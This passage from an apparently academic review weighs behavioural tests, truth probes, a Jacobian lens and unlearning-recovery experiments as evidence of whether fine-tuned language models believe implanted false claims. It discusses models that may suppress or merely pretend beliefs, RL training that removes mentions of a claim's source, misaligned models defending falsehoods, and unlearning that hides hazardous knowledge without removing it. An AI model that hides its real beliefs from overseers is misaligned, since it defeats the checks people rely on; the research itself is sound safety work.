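On either view, a probe can't overrule behaviour. But nobody can test a model in every situation, so a probe may give a useful clue to how it would respond in untested ones. Suppose a model has answered 450 °F and acted on it in every test, while a probe classes 350 °F as true. A superficialist would take this as a reason to look for situations in which the model uses 350 °F, and would drop the suspicion if a thorough search found none. How much searching the clue justifies depends on how well probes have predicted behaviour before. They predicted it poorly in the persona experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues, so the clue is weak.

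This view also discounts recovery evidence, because a disposition belongs to a system as it is now, and retraining produces a system with different weights. If a model would say 350 °F after another round of training, that doesn't show that it believes this today, just as your ability to learn Finnish doesn't show that you speak it.

None of this rules out suppression. Schwitzgebel allows that circumstances can mask a disposition, as when an actor prepares to play someone who loves plaid dungarees. Fine-tuning might mask the original claim in the same way, and then the model should answer 350 °F in some situation without any change to its weights. But if there is no such situation, the superficialist has to say that the model doesn't believe the original claim, even if its weights still hold everything it knew about baking cakes. Critics will find this hard to accept, and some philosophers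 who take dispositions seriously don't rely on them alone. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) consider both internal representations and dispositions to act when asking whether a language model has beliefs.

### One number behind sixteen responses

If belief is whatever best predicts action, then one can measure how well a supposed belief predicts what a model does. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) reports a test of whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict a model's responses to many different requests.

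The cases cover three subjects, with 500 in each. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to identify the werewolves among them, and the unknown is whether a particular player is a werewolf. The third concerns social science experiments, and the unknown is whether the average outcome was higher under one condition than under the other.

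For each case, they asked for 16 outputs in separate prompts. One is a numerical probability. Two are ratings, one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely" and one that picks a range of probabilities. The other 13 are yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these comes without further guidance, and the other 12 state the stakes in three equivalent ways, each at four levels. At one level, for example, the model is told to screen if the probability of disease is at least 20%, offered a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not, or told that missing a sick patient costs four times as much as screening a healthy one. Anyone who maximises expected points or minimises expected costs will say yes in all three versions when they put the probability above 20%.

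Smolin and Wilder then suppose that the model has, for each case, a degree of belief z between 0 and 1. They never observe z directly. They infer it from the outputs, which they treat as independent of each other once z is given. For yes-or-no decision j, the probability of a yes (a_j = 1) follows

logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The slope β_j has to be positive, so a higher z always makes a yes more likely. Yes becomes the more probable answer where logit(z) = −α_j/β_j, and changing α_j shifts that point. If a model follows the 20% rule with a slope of 3, α_j is about 4.16, and the probability of a yes is 50% at z = 0.2, about 83% at z = 0.3, and about 8% at z = 0.1. A larger slope makes the change more abrupt. The numerical probabilities vary around z, which puts z on the probability scale.

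The restrictions matter because a single real number can encode any pattern of behaviour if the decoding rule is complicated enough. If a simple rule works, that is a real finding about the model.

To test it, the researchers estimated the α's and β's on most of the cases and set a fifth aside. For each case set aside, they inferred z from the three probability judgements alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases ranked in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable of the nine models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variance in their outputs. Less capable models scored much lower. Their decisions still tended to rise with z, but the relationship was weak and noisy. The strongest models came close to saying yes when z was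 above a fixed threshold and no when it was below.

Further checks support the single number. Neither a second latent number nor more flexible curves noticeably improved the predictions. For the strongest models, a rule estimated on two subjects also predicted decisions in the third, and a rule estimated on two ways of stating the stakes predicted decisions under the third. In weaker models, the wording changed the threshold, and accepting a bet often took a higher z than making the same choice when the prompt didn't mention betting. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models may still have degrees of belief but do not hold them directly as probabilities.

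Part of the coherence may come from the prompts, which ask the model to reason before it answers. A model that first writes down an estimate of 25% and then compares it with the stated threshold will look consistent. This is arguably a legitimate way to act on a belief, but it doesn't show how the same models behave when they answer without reasoning first. All the decisions were also single responses, and Smolin and Wilder note that it is not yet known whether the predictions hold in other kinds of task. They add that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models have beliefs.

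### Applying the method to an implanted claim

Smolin and Wilder's method would need some adapting for models with implanted claims, which they did not test. It requires many cases with different values of z, and the cake temperature is only one case. A researcher could use several hundred factual claims, most of them untouched by fine-tuning and a few implanted. For each claim, the model would state a probability, accept or decline bets, and make practical choices that depend on whether the claim is true, such as which temperature to write into the oven's code.

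The researcher would estimate the α's and β's on the untouched claims, keep them fixed, and then infer z for "cakes bake at 450 °F" once from the model's statements and once from its choices. A single degree of belief would describe the model well if the two values were 0.95 and 0.90, but not if they were 0.95 and 0.20.

A poor fit could have several causes, and general incoherence is the first to rule out. The belief-depth experiments mostly used Llama 3.3 70B. Its predecessor, Llama 3.1 70B, was one of Smolin and Wilder's nine models and gave usable answers to all 16 prompts in only 63% of the Werewolf cases. A misfit on implanted claims means little unless the same model fits well on untouched claims and also fit well on the implanted claims before fine-tuning.

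Another possibility is that the belief shifts between prompts. In a separate experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. A request for oven code and a quiz question might likewise lead the model to reason differently, so it could be coherent within each conversation but not across them.

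Suppose neither explanation works, and the choices agree with each other but not with the statements. Two latent numbers would then predict the model's behaviour better than one. We would expect this from suppression, in which training changes the statements but not the choices. If the misfit instead has no pattern, an interpretationist will conclude that the model has no definite belief about cake temperatures, because no assignment of belief predicts what it does.

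A good fit would not be enough to show belief, because a single number would also fit the choices of a model that pretends consistently. The test would therefore have to include choices in which acting on a falsehood does real harm, like those Slocum and colleagues used to tell pretending from belief.

### Why trained answers count for less

The main objection to letting behaviour decide is that fine-tuning changes behaviour, and direct answers most easily. In Smolin and Wilder's strongest models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other outputs combined. But nobody had trained those models to state one thing about kidney disease while leaving their decisions unchanged. Assertion-level fine-tuning may have that effect, so a result from ordinary models can't show that a fine-tuned model's answers are reliable evidence of what it believes.

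There is also some reason to doubt that a model's assertions carry as much weight as a person's. Asserting something commits a person to believing it, which is why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd even though it could be true. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on this puzzle, known as Moore's paradox. The models mostly recognised that such sentences are odd. They accepted them far more often, by 53 percentage points on average with reasoning switched on, when the speaker was a pupil reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, since reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit the reader to believing it.

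However, the models' judgements about what a speaker might believe, given what she says, did not match their judgements about what a speaker with those beliefs would say. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. Their experiments don't show that models assert things they disbelieve, but they make it less safe to assume that a model that answers "450 °F" is vouching for it, as a baker giving advice would. The model may be closer to the pupil with the worksheet.

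Defenders of the behavioural view can accept all of this, since none of them equates belief with giving the right answer to a direct question. They give a response less weight the more directly training targeted it, so inferences, actions and answers under challenge count for more than direct answers. The model should say 450 °F when asked, whether fine-tuning revised its original belief or only suppressed it, but it should budget for ovens that wear out sooner only if the belief was revised.

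*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) formalises this idea for actions. If a nearly rational agent bases its choices on the probability it states, those choices should provide no further information about the truth. The researchers test this by predicting the truth from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the action together. If adding the action improves the prediction, the agent must "know more than they say". Suppose that a model asserts 40 implanted claims, 20 true and 20 false, with equal confidence, but relies more on the true ones when carrying out tasks. Its actions would then contain information about the truth that its assertions lack, which would be purely behavioural evidence of suppression.

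What counts as untrained behaviour depends on the training. Synthetic documents about cakes can include recipes and oven manuals, so writing a recipe that calls for 450 °F may be close to what the model was trained on. Conditions that the documents didn't cover provide better evidence. Slocum and colleagues trained models on English documents and asked questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, and the SDF models gave the implanted answer as often as in English. Surrounding a question with up to ten distracting clauses made no difference either, which counts against the idea that the models had only learned to give the implanted answer in response to certain words.

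Some tests of action are weaker than they look. In one, Slocum and colleagues asked the model trained on the Fibonacci claim to improve a trading algorithm, and it built the invented theory into its plan and code. But the task description mentioned that traders seem to cluster their orders around certain percentage levels, which nearly suggests the claim. The "action" was also text, like everything a language model produces. Schwitzgebel points out that a behaviourist who requires bodily action would deny that a purely text-based model could believe anything.

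A model's answers under challenge are harder to rank as evidence than its inferences. Belief* has to be stable only in the absence of new evidence, and "You were just finetuned on something false" is new evidence, so a reasonable believer might waver. Standing firm is ambiguous too, since the misaligned models in the persona study stood by obvious falsehoods that they had no apparent reason to believe. When Slocum and colleagues confronted SDF models with outside facts that contradicted an implanted claim, the models often kept both, saying vaguely that the matter required a nuanced understanding. They held on to the claim by not drawing its consequences, which meets Schwitzgebel's condition on stability but not the ones on inference.

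The ranking doesn't settle the gravity case. The model reasoned from the inverse-cube law but rejected it when asked for errors, and the ranking places both inference and answers under challenge above direct answers, but neither above the other. One could favour inference, because asking the model to criticise a text reveals that the text contains an error. But physics problems about gravity are close to the training material, so the argument for inference would rest mostly on the model's estimates about distant planets. SDF models also did poorly on egregious claims in the Context Comparison test, where the model isn't told that any particular text is wrong.

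An interpretationist would look for the combination of belief and desire that predicts both halves of the behaviour. Perhaps the model believes the inverse-square law and tends to go along with its training until someone asks for errors. Or perhaps it believes the inverse-cube law and, when told to find a mistake, names whichever claim most textbooks would dispute. To test these interpretations, one could give the model a text that contains both the inverse-cube law and an unrelated error, such as a wrong date for Newton's birth, and ask for a single mistake. On the second interpretation, it should be willing to name the date. One could also give it a text that correctly states the inverse-square law and see whether it objects.

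If further tests like these also gave mixed results, Schwitzgebel would treat the model as a case of in-between belief. He also recommends ascribing belief* whenever that is good enough for the purpose at hand. A teacher who wants to know which formula the model will apply to homework problems can say that it believes the inverse-cube law, while an editor who wants to know whether it would catch the law as an error in a manuscript should not. Both would predict correctly, but neither description has been shown to predict well in unfamiliar kinds of situation, so they are much less help there.

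## The view that internal representations decide

Fine-tuning most directly controls a model's output. A developer who wanted a model to convincingly imitate the belief that cakes bake at 450 °F could train it on questions about cake temperature, then on oven code, bakery budgets and replies to sceptical users. Each kind of training text would make another behavioural test less useful as evidence of belief. On this view, only the model's internal state can distinguish believing the claim from acting as if it were true. Slocum and colleagues give a cautious version of the argument. Training might make a model act as if a statement were true without believing it, but one might expect such a model to represent the statement differently from facts it knows.

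The argument works only if belief consists in something inside the model and a tool can still detect it after fine-tuning has changed the network. The second condition has proved harder to meet.

### Belief as a stored representation

Representationalism is the view that to believe something is to have an internal representation with that content, which plays a certain role in the mind. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, its best-known defender, thought that these representations resemble sentences, but one can be a representationalist without accepting that. Philosophers often explain the view with the metaphor of a belief box. Someone who believes that it is raining has a representation meaning "it is raining" in her belief box, while someone who only hopes so has it in another box. The boxes stand for roles, not places in the brain. A representation in the belief box can serve as a premise in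 reasoning, and it combines with desires to produce action.

Representationalists can easily describe pretence. An actor playing a baker who insists that 450 °F is the right oven temperature represents that claim and works out what the baker would say next, but she keeps it apart from the claims she accepts. Schwitzgebel would look for the difference between pretence and belief in how she is disposed to behave off stage. A representationalist holds that the difference lies in how her mind stores the claim, and that her behaviour is only evidence of it. They could disagree about an actor who had lost any tendency to step out of the role, and a model that has had enough fine-tuning may resemble her.

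A probe can show only part of what representationalism requires. Even if it can detect from the activations whether a statement is true, the model may not use that information. One could probably train a probe to recognise sentences from cookery books, but that wouldn't show that the model has any belief about where the sentences came from.

### What early truth probes detected

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model takes to be true without relying on its answers or on human labels. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". They removed the average difference between the "yes" and "no" activations, so that a probe could not simply detect the word, and then searched for the probe p that made this quantity smallest:

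[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The squared bracket is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The other term stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. Across six models and ten datasets, the resulting probes were on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. As a representationalist would hope, they also stayed accurate when a misleading prompt led a model to answer wrongly.

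However, as Levinstein and Herrmann pointed out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), properties other than truth also make the quantity small, such as being what most people believe. Exactly one of "cakes bake at 350 °F" and its denial agrees with most recipes, so a probe for agreement with recipes would do as well as a probe for truth. They also found that probes trained on simple affirmative statements often did little better than guessing on negated ones, whereas a probe that detects what a model believes should work on both.

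Later work supported the objection to unsupervised probes. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) added one of two random words to the end of each text, and the probes often learned to detect which word had been added. When the text gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes often learned to detect that opinion.

Probes trained on labelled statements have held up better. For *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark collected simple statements about subjects such as the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words, including negated statements, for which the true version is often the less probable text. Probes trained on one subject often worked on another. When the researchers shifted the activations of a false statement along the probe's direction, the model became more likely to label the statement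 true. This shows that the model was using the information the probe detected, at least in that task. Herrmann and Levinstein later included such use among their four proposed conditions for counting an internal state as a belief.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why negation causes problems for truth probes. They found one direction in models' activations that separates true from false statements, whether affirmative or negated, and another along which true and false switch sides when a statement contains "not". A probe trained only on affirmative statements picks up a mixture of the two directions.

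The models in these experiments had not been fine-tuned on falsehoods. Fine-tuning a model on 40,000 documents about the 450 °F claim makes the claim familiar and probable, so it is harder to rule out that a probe is tracking one of those properties instead of truth. A probe that tracks familiarity could shift towards "true" even if the model's belief has not changed. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their own probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

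### When fine-tuning moves the truth direction

The weights w of a truth probe define a direction in the space of activations, and statements further along it score as more likely to be true. Fine-tuning can rotate this direction, so a probe trained on the original model may no longer measure the same thing. To see how far it has moved, one can train a second probe on the fine-tuned model and compute the cosine of the angle between the two:

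cos θ = (w₁·w₂) / (|w₁| |w₂|)

A cosine of 1 means that the directions are identical, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions will almost always have a cosine near 0. Sturgeon and colleagues report these values:

| Fine-tuning | Model and layer | Cosine with the original probe |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Qwen 2.5 14B, layer 32 | 0.35 |
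| Emergent misalignment | Qwen 3 8B, layer 24 | 0.49 |
| Emergent misalignment | Llama 3.3 70B, layer 56 | 0.58 |
| Character training | Llama 3.3 70B, layer 56 | 0.40 |
| Persona fine-tuning | Llama 3.3 70B, layer 56 | 0.82 |
| Persona fine-tuning | Llama 3.3 70B, layer 30 | 0.97 |

Sturgeon and colleagues contrast the cosine of 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees, with the 0.97 for persona fine-tuning. They suggest that misalignment training reshapes a model's worldview, while persona fine-tuning only selects a character that the model already contains. But the two figures come from different layers, and at layer 56 the cosines are closer, at 0.58 and 0.82. Character training also rotated the direction further than misalignment training did on the same model, although Sturgeon and colleagues consider its effect on beliefs shallower. The amount of rotation therefore seems a poor measure of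 how much a model's beliefs have changed.

The layer also affects whether a probe works on text in chat format. The researchers trained their probes on plain text but applied them to chat-format text. On Llama, the original probe still separated known truths from known falsehoods in chat format at layer 56, with an AUC of 0.92, but at layers 24 to 30 it did no better than guessing. AUC is the probability that a random truth scores higher than a random falsehood, so guessing would give 0.5. Some of the study's results for Llama come from layer 30, including the smaller of its two gaps for character training. A probe that fails on known facts can still produce a consistent gap, but it's hard to say what that gap measures.

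#### Retraining the probe

Retraining the probe on each fine-tuned model allows for rotation of the truth direction, but the new probe will learn whatever now separates the labelled truths from the labelled falsehoods. Suppose fine-tuning damages the model's representation of truth but leaves its representation of familiarity intact. Since most of the labelled truths are also more familiar than the falsehoods, the new probe could switch to familiarity and remain accurate on known facts, so testing it on those facts would not reveal the switch.

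A retrained probe may also miss information that remains along the old direction. The new probe might classify an implanted claim as true while the old one still classifies it as false. This disagreement could be a trace of suppression or an effect of using an outdated probe, but researchers will notice it only if they run both.

#### Calibrating the scores

Sturgeon and colleagues place claims on a scale where 0 is the average known falsehood and 1 is the average known truth. A claim's position on this scale depends on the distance between the two averages as well as on the claim itself.

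Suppose that "cakes bake at 450 °F" scores 0.5 points above the average known falsehood, both before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, known truths score 8 points above known falsehoods, so the claim is 0.5/8, or about 0.06, of the way from falsehood to truth. After fine-tuning, the gap is only 2 points, so the claim is 0.5/2, or 0.25, of the way. Only the gap between known truths and known falsehoods has changed, but the claim appears to have moved almost a fifth of the way towards truth.

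Something like this may have happened in the character-trained Llama. The table compares ways of scoring the same models. The figures for character training are gaps between falsehoods the persona would have accepted and those it would have rejected. The figures for misalignment are shifts in statements that deny historical atrocities.

| Fine-tuned model | Original probe and scale | Original direction, new scale | Retrained probe and new scale |
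|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, character training | about +0.04 | +0.39 | +0.201 |
| Qwen 3 8B, character training | +0.05 | +0.08 | +0.089 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, misalignment | +0.48 | not reported | +0.29 |
| Qwen 3 8B, misalignment | +0.52 | not reported | +0.16 |

For the character-trained Llama, recalculating the scale without changing the direction makes the gap about ten times as large. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the original scale hid a real shift. But the two sets of falsehoods had nearly equal scores before training, so a tenfold increase suggests that known truths and falsehoods ended up only about a tenth as far apart along the original direction. One could equally say that the recalculated scale, having shrunk, exaggerates a small shift. To choose between these descriptions, we would need to know whether the rest of the network responds to a claim's absolute position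 along the direction or to its position relative to other claims.

The misalignment results are more reliable. The original probe and scale give larger shifts than the retrained probe does, so retraining did not create the effect. The size of the effect is still uncertain, since the two estimates for Qwen differ by more than a factor of three.

Calibration against known facts doesn't remove every general shift. When the researchers trained Llama on three harmful datasets instead of one, the shift in statements about atrocities rose to +0.51. Part of that shift was the whole scale moving, which also raised unrelated control statements. Without those controls, that part would have looked like a change in the model's beliefs about history.

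Another possibility was that the retrained probes were detecting the subject matter of a persona's beliefs instead of their truth. To test this, the researchers found the direction u (a vector of length 1) that separates statements the persona would accept from those it would reject, and removed it from every activation:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

For character training, 61% of the gap remained on Llama and 78% on Qwen. This is evidence that the probe detects more than what the persona would say. But the procedure removes only one direction, so familiarity or plausibility could still account for some of the remaining gap.

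### Distinguishable does not mean disbelieved

Adversarial probes picked out most of the falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues had implanted, which might suggest that the model believed all along that they were false.

However, a linear boundary between two groups of statements is often easy to find. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe to separate falsehoods that a persona would have accepted from falsehoods that it would have rejected, and the probe was 95.2% accurate. The probe's direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. A model's activations carry information about many properties of a statement, and a probe can use any of them to tell two groups apart.

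Slocum and colleagues controlled for synthetic origin by including implanted true claims, which pushes the probe towards features that only the implanted falsehoods have. Falsity is one such feature, but the documents may also differ. A language model writing about an inverse-cube law of gravity will probably present the law as more surprising than an ordinary fact. The control works only to the extent that the documents about true claims are equally surprising.

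The researchers compared an adversarial probe's direction with the features of a sparse autoencoder to see what the probe was using. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. The researchers examined the 20 features most strongly aligned with the probe, in either direction. One that pointed towards "false" responds to incorrect claims about history and geography, such as the claim that Toronto is the capital of Canada. Another responds to conspiracy theories. Both are roughly what one would expect if the model represents the implanted claims as false.

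Other features are harder to interpret. One feature that pointed towards "false" responds to hypothetical scenarios, such as a baseball thrown at 90% of the speed of light. Features that pointed towards "true" respond to normality, or to cautious and conventional choices. Slocum and colleagues found that the synthetic documents contain many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and suspect that the probe relies on this difference. A model may represent a claim as surprising and still believe it, as most people do when they learn that the Eiffel Tower grows in summer.

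A representationalist would find the hypothetical feature more interesting. Supposing something for the sake of argument is a standard example of representing a claim without believing it, so a model that stored the inverse-cube law alongside "what if" scenarios might be reasoning from the law without accepting it. But the feature responds to scenarios that defy ordinary physics, and an inverse-cube law resembles those in content. One could test whether this resemblance explains the activation by implanting true claims that sound equally strange. If they also activate the feature, it is responding to strangeness rather than supposition.

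The comparison used a slightly different probe from the main experiment, trained on all 60 subjects at once. Alignment between a feature and the probe also doesn't show how much the feature contributed to any particular classification. The analysis gives good reason to suspect that the probe combines falsity with other properties, but it doesn't establish the proportions.

### Counting words for falsehood

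Sutradhar and Roger report a case in which training targeted the test of belief itself. They wanted one model that would believe any claim placed in a "facts" tag in its system prompt, so that they wouldn't have to train a new model for each claim. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand false claims, with each document's claim in the tag before it, and added some documents about true claims. They then tested the model on claims it had never trained on.

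The model often acted on the new claims but sometimes wrote that "the provided facts state" them, as if it were following an instruction. The researchers therefore added reinforcement learning, in which another model read each response, including the reasoning, and rewarded only responses that treated the claim as true and never mentioned the prompt as its source. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that this could teach a model to stop mentioning the tag without changing what it believes, so they needed evidence from inside the model.

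#### How the Jacobian lens works

They used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It translates activations from the middle of the network into words. The calculation for one token at one layer has four steps:

1. Take the activations h at that layer.
2. Multiply them by a matrix J, which approximates how a change at that layer would affect the final layer.
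3. Pass the result through the model's own output step, which gives a score to every token in its vocabulary.
4. Count how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens mean something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken".

The list of falsity words has 15 in English and 35 in Chinese, because Qwen's activations often translate into Chinese. The researchers average the count over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36. A reading of 0.5 means an average of one falsity word in every two lists of ten.

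They took one set of readings just after the model had processed the tag and before it had written anything:

| Model | Claim in the tag | Falsity reading |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| SDF on one claim | The false claim it was trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF on one claim | Other false claims | 0.324 |
| Trained with the tag | New false claim | 0.013 |
| Trained with the tag | True | 0.010 |

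For the model trained with the tag, a new false claim was almost indistinguishable from a true one. Readings taken while models were responding showed a similar pattern, and the falsity words did not return after reinforcement learning.

#### Checking the lens after training

A low reading might mean that the model no longer treats the claim as false, or that fine-tuning has changed the activations so much that the old lens can't translate them. To test the second possibility, Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens to each fine-tuned model, and the results hardly changed. With the new lenses, the readings for false and true claims differed by at most 0.004 in every model trained with the tag.

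They also placed simple false statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection in the system prompt, with and without the tag. Without the tag, the reading was 1.74 in the original model and between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. With the tag, it was 1.46 in the original model and 0.01 or less in the trained ones. So training reduced the reading by about four fifths even for false statements that the tag did not mark as facts. The training seems to have affected how the model processes any false statement in a system prompt.

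The model may have become more credulous. The researchers asked whether various entities were real or fictional, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. The original model gave the invented entities an average probability of 0.008 of being real, compared with 0.116 for the model trained with the tag and 0.343 for ordinary SDF models. The ordinary SDF models still mostly recognised Hogwarts and other well-known fictions as fictional. An implanted claim could therefore seem more true partly because the model accepts unfamiliar things more readily.

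A less interesting explanation is that training suppressed words like "incorrect" but left the model's judgement of the claim intact. The lens translates activations into tokens the model is inclined to produce. The synthetic documents contained no hedging and no allusions to the true facts, so training on them may have made such words less likely to appear after a system prompt, however the model judged the claim. Refitting the lens would not detect this, because a new lens would correctly show that the words were missing. Ordinary SDF doesn't remove the words altogether, since models trained on one claim still had a reading of 0.324 for other false claims. But the training with the tag covered about a thousand claims, always after a system prompt, and could have had a more general effect.

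#### A near-zero reading and a claim the model gives up

The behavioural evidence for belief is weaker than the evidence from the lens. In one test, the researchers asked a model whether the claim in the tag was accurate, then told it that reliable sources contradicted the claim, and finally that authoritative references stated the opposite. They ran four conversations for each of 80 false claims and counted a conversation as a success only if the model asserted the claim at the start and still asserted it after both rebuttals.

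| Model | Claim held after two rebuttals | Correlation between falsity reading and holding the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6% | too little variation to calculate |
| Trained with the tag | 47% | +0.03 (95% interval −0.20 to +0.26) |
| Trained with the tag, then reinforcement learning | 55% | −0.37 (95% interval −0.53 to −0.16) |

Taken alone, the lens suggests that the trained models accept nearly all of the claims, but the models did not maintain them in about half of the conversations. The conflict is real but somewhat milder than it looks, because the failures include conversations in which the model never asserted the claim. A model that believes a claim might also reasonably yield to someone who says they have checked the references, so it would help to know how often the same models abandon true facts under the same pressure.

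The measurements also come from different situations, since the readings in this comparison come from ordinary responses, while the model gives up the claim when the user disputes it. Falsity words might well reappear in the activations once the user objects. Applying the lens to the replies after each rebuttal would be a simple test of this.

The correlations test more specifically whether a model tends to abandon the claims with higher falsity readings. If the lens detects disbelief, the correlation between a claim's falsity reading and the model holding that claim should be negative, and it was moderately negative in the model trained with reinforcement learning. A claim that this model never held had a 79% chance of having a higher reading than one it did hold. In the model without reinforcement learning, the figure was 47%, which is no better than guessing. Most of that model's readings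 were close to zero, so they may have varied too little to reveal a relationship, but the result doesn't support using the lens on individual claims in that model.

Across the three models, lower readings go with holding the claim more often. But this pattern comes mostly from comparing one untrained model with two closely related trained ones. Training could have lowered the readings and raised the persistence through separate effects.

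### When a probe result can override behaviour

Trusting a probe over behaviour is most justified when training directly targeted the behaviour, such as the answer "450 °F", because that behaviour is then weak evidence of belief. If the model also uses 450 °F in unfamiliar tasks and defends it when challenged, a contrary probe reading should prompt more testing before concluding that the model's original belief was only suppressed.

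The strength of a probe's evidence also depends on whether it classifies the implanted claim as true or false. For an obscure subject like Roman concrete, 40,000 synthetic documents probably outnumber the pretraining documents about it. A probe that tracked familiarity would tend to classify the implanted claim as true, so a "true" reading is weak evidence of belief. A "false" reading is harder to attribute to familiarity. Cake temperature is a worse test case because pretraining text probably contains so many recipes at 350 °F that a probe for familiarity could still score the original claim higher.

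A reading that 450 °F is false and 350 °F true would be strong enough to override trained answers if it met these conditions:

- A probe from the original model and a probe retrained on the fine-tuned model both give the result, and it doesn't depend on how the scores are calibrated.
- Both probes separate known truths from known falsehoods at the same layer and in the same format as the statements about cakes.
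- They classify implanted true claims as true, including some whose documents express as much surprise as those about 450 °F.
- Scores for unrelated falsehoods show no general shift of the same size.
- The reading comes from the same kind of conversation as the answer that it is supposed to override.
- Training did not target the probe or the words that the instrument counts.

A "true" reading that met the same conditions still shouldn't override a model's repeated rejection of the claim, because prompted models had such readings on the standard probe and then abandoned the claim when challenged. An adversarial probe that distinguishes an implanted claim from truths shouldn't override other evidence by itself, since the difference may be unrelated to belief.

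The most convincing additional evidence would come from an intervention like Marks and Tegmark's. Researchers could have the fine-tuned model write code for a smart oven while they shift its activations for the cake temperature along the truth direction. If the code changes from 450 °F to 350 °F, and equal shifts along random directions leave it at 450 °F, the model is using what the probe detects. If the code stays the same, the probe may be detecting information about truth that doesn't affect what the model does, and a representationalist would have no reason to call that information a belief.

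## The view that recoverability decides

Behavioural tests and probes both examine the model as fine-tuning left it. A third approach is to train it a little more, on something other than cakes, and see whether it goes back to answering 350 °F. On this view, if it does, the model must have been suppressing the original claim, because nothing in the new training could have put the claim back if fine-tuning had removed it.

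This reasoning comes mostly from research on unlearning, where it concerns what a model knows. Applying it to what a model believes requires another premise, which is much harder to defend.

### Hidden or removed

Deeb and Roger define removal with an example about the World Health Organization, which dates from 1948. Imagine that it dated from 1949 instead, and that the model had learned this in pretraining. If unlearning completely removes the information, the weights should end up the same in both cases, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

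I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer (1948 or 1949), θ is the weights after the original training, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the model recovers an answer it couldn't have guessed, without being taught it again, the mutual information wasn't zero, so unlearning had hidden the fact without removing it.

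Other papers reach similar conclusions about current methods. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) describes unlearning as superficial suppression. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "true forgetting" only when the resulting model is equivalent to one retrained without the unwanted data. None of the methods it reviews achieves this.

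These papers are all about knowledge. Drawing a conclusion about belief from them requires assuming that a model still accepts whatever information its weights retain about the original claim, and nothing in the definition of removal supports that assumption.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger retrain the model on one set of facts, T, and test it on an independent set, V, so that retraining doesn't teach it the tested answers again. In their experiments, mostly on Llama 3 8B, T had 628 questions and V had 157.

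They tested three unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the loss on text the model should forget and lowers it on text it should keep. RMU disrupts the model's activations on the text it should forget. The third trains the model on incorrect answers. On facts from pretraining, including the dates of twentieth-century events and hazardous scientific knowledge, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three. In one test, they made RMU so strong that accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%, but retraining still restored high accuracy on the dates.

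Training on incorrect answers is the most similar of the three methods to implanting a claim, but the resemblance is limited. Deeb and Roger wrote a passage for every wrong option of each question, so the model trained on several incompatible falsehoods at once. This method also lowered accuracy less than the other two did. A model trained on thousands of documents that consistently give 450 °F has a single replacement for the original claim and might retain less of the original.

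Facts that the model had learned through fine-tuning gave a different result. Deeb and Roger taught it birth years for invented people and then applied the same unlearning methods. Recovery was high for RMU but under 35% for the other two. When they retrained a model that had never seen the birth years, it reached at most 31.2% accuracy on V, so recovery under 35% is roughly what one would expect if nothing remained. They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to reverse, though they tried only one dataset of this kind.

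The temperature for cakes comes from pretraining, so the 88% figure is more relevant. An experiment that first taught a model about an invented cake, then implanted a different temperature, would be cleaner but could overstate how much fine-tuning erases. Rupa and Andy (2026) give another reason for caution in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*. Their probe for text that a small model had memorised in pretraining did no better than chance on a string they had inserted by fine-tuning.

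#### When nothing comes back

A failed recovery test could mean that the information is gone or that the test is too weak to find it. To check their test, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew still contained the facts it was trained to unlearn. They taught it the invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, so the layers that stored the facts did not change. Accuracy on those birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

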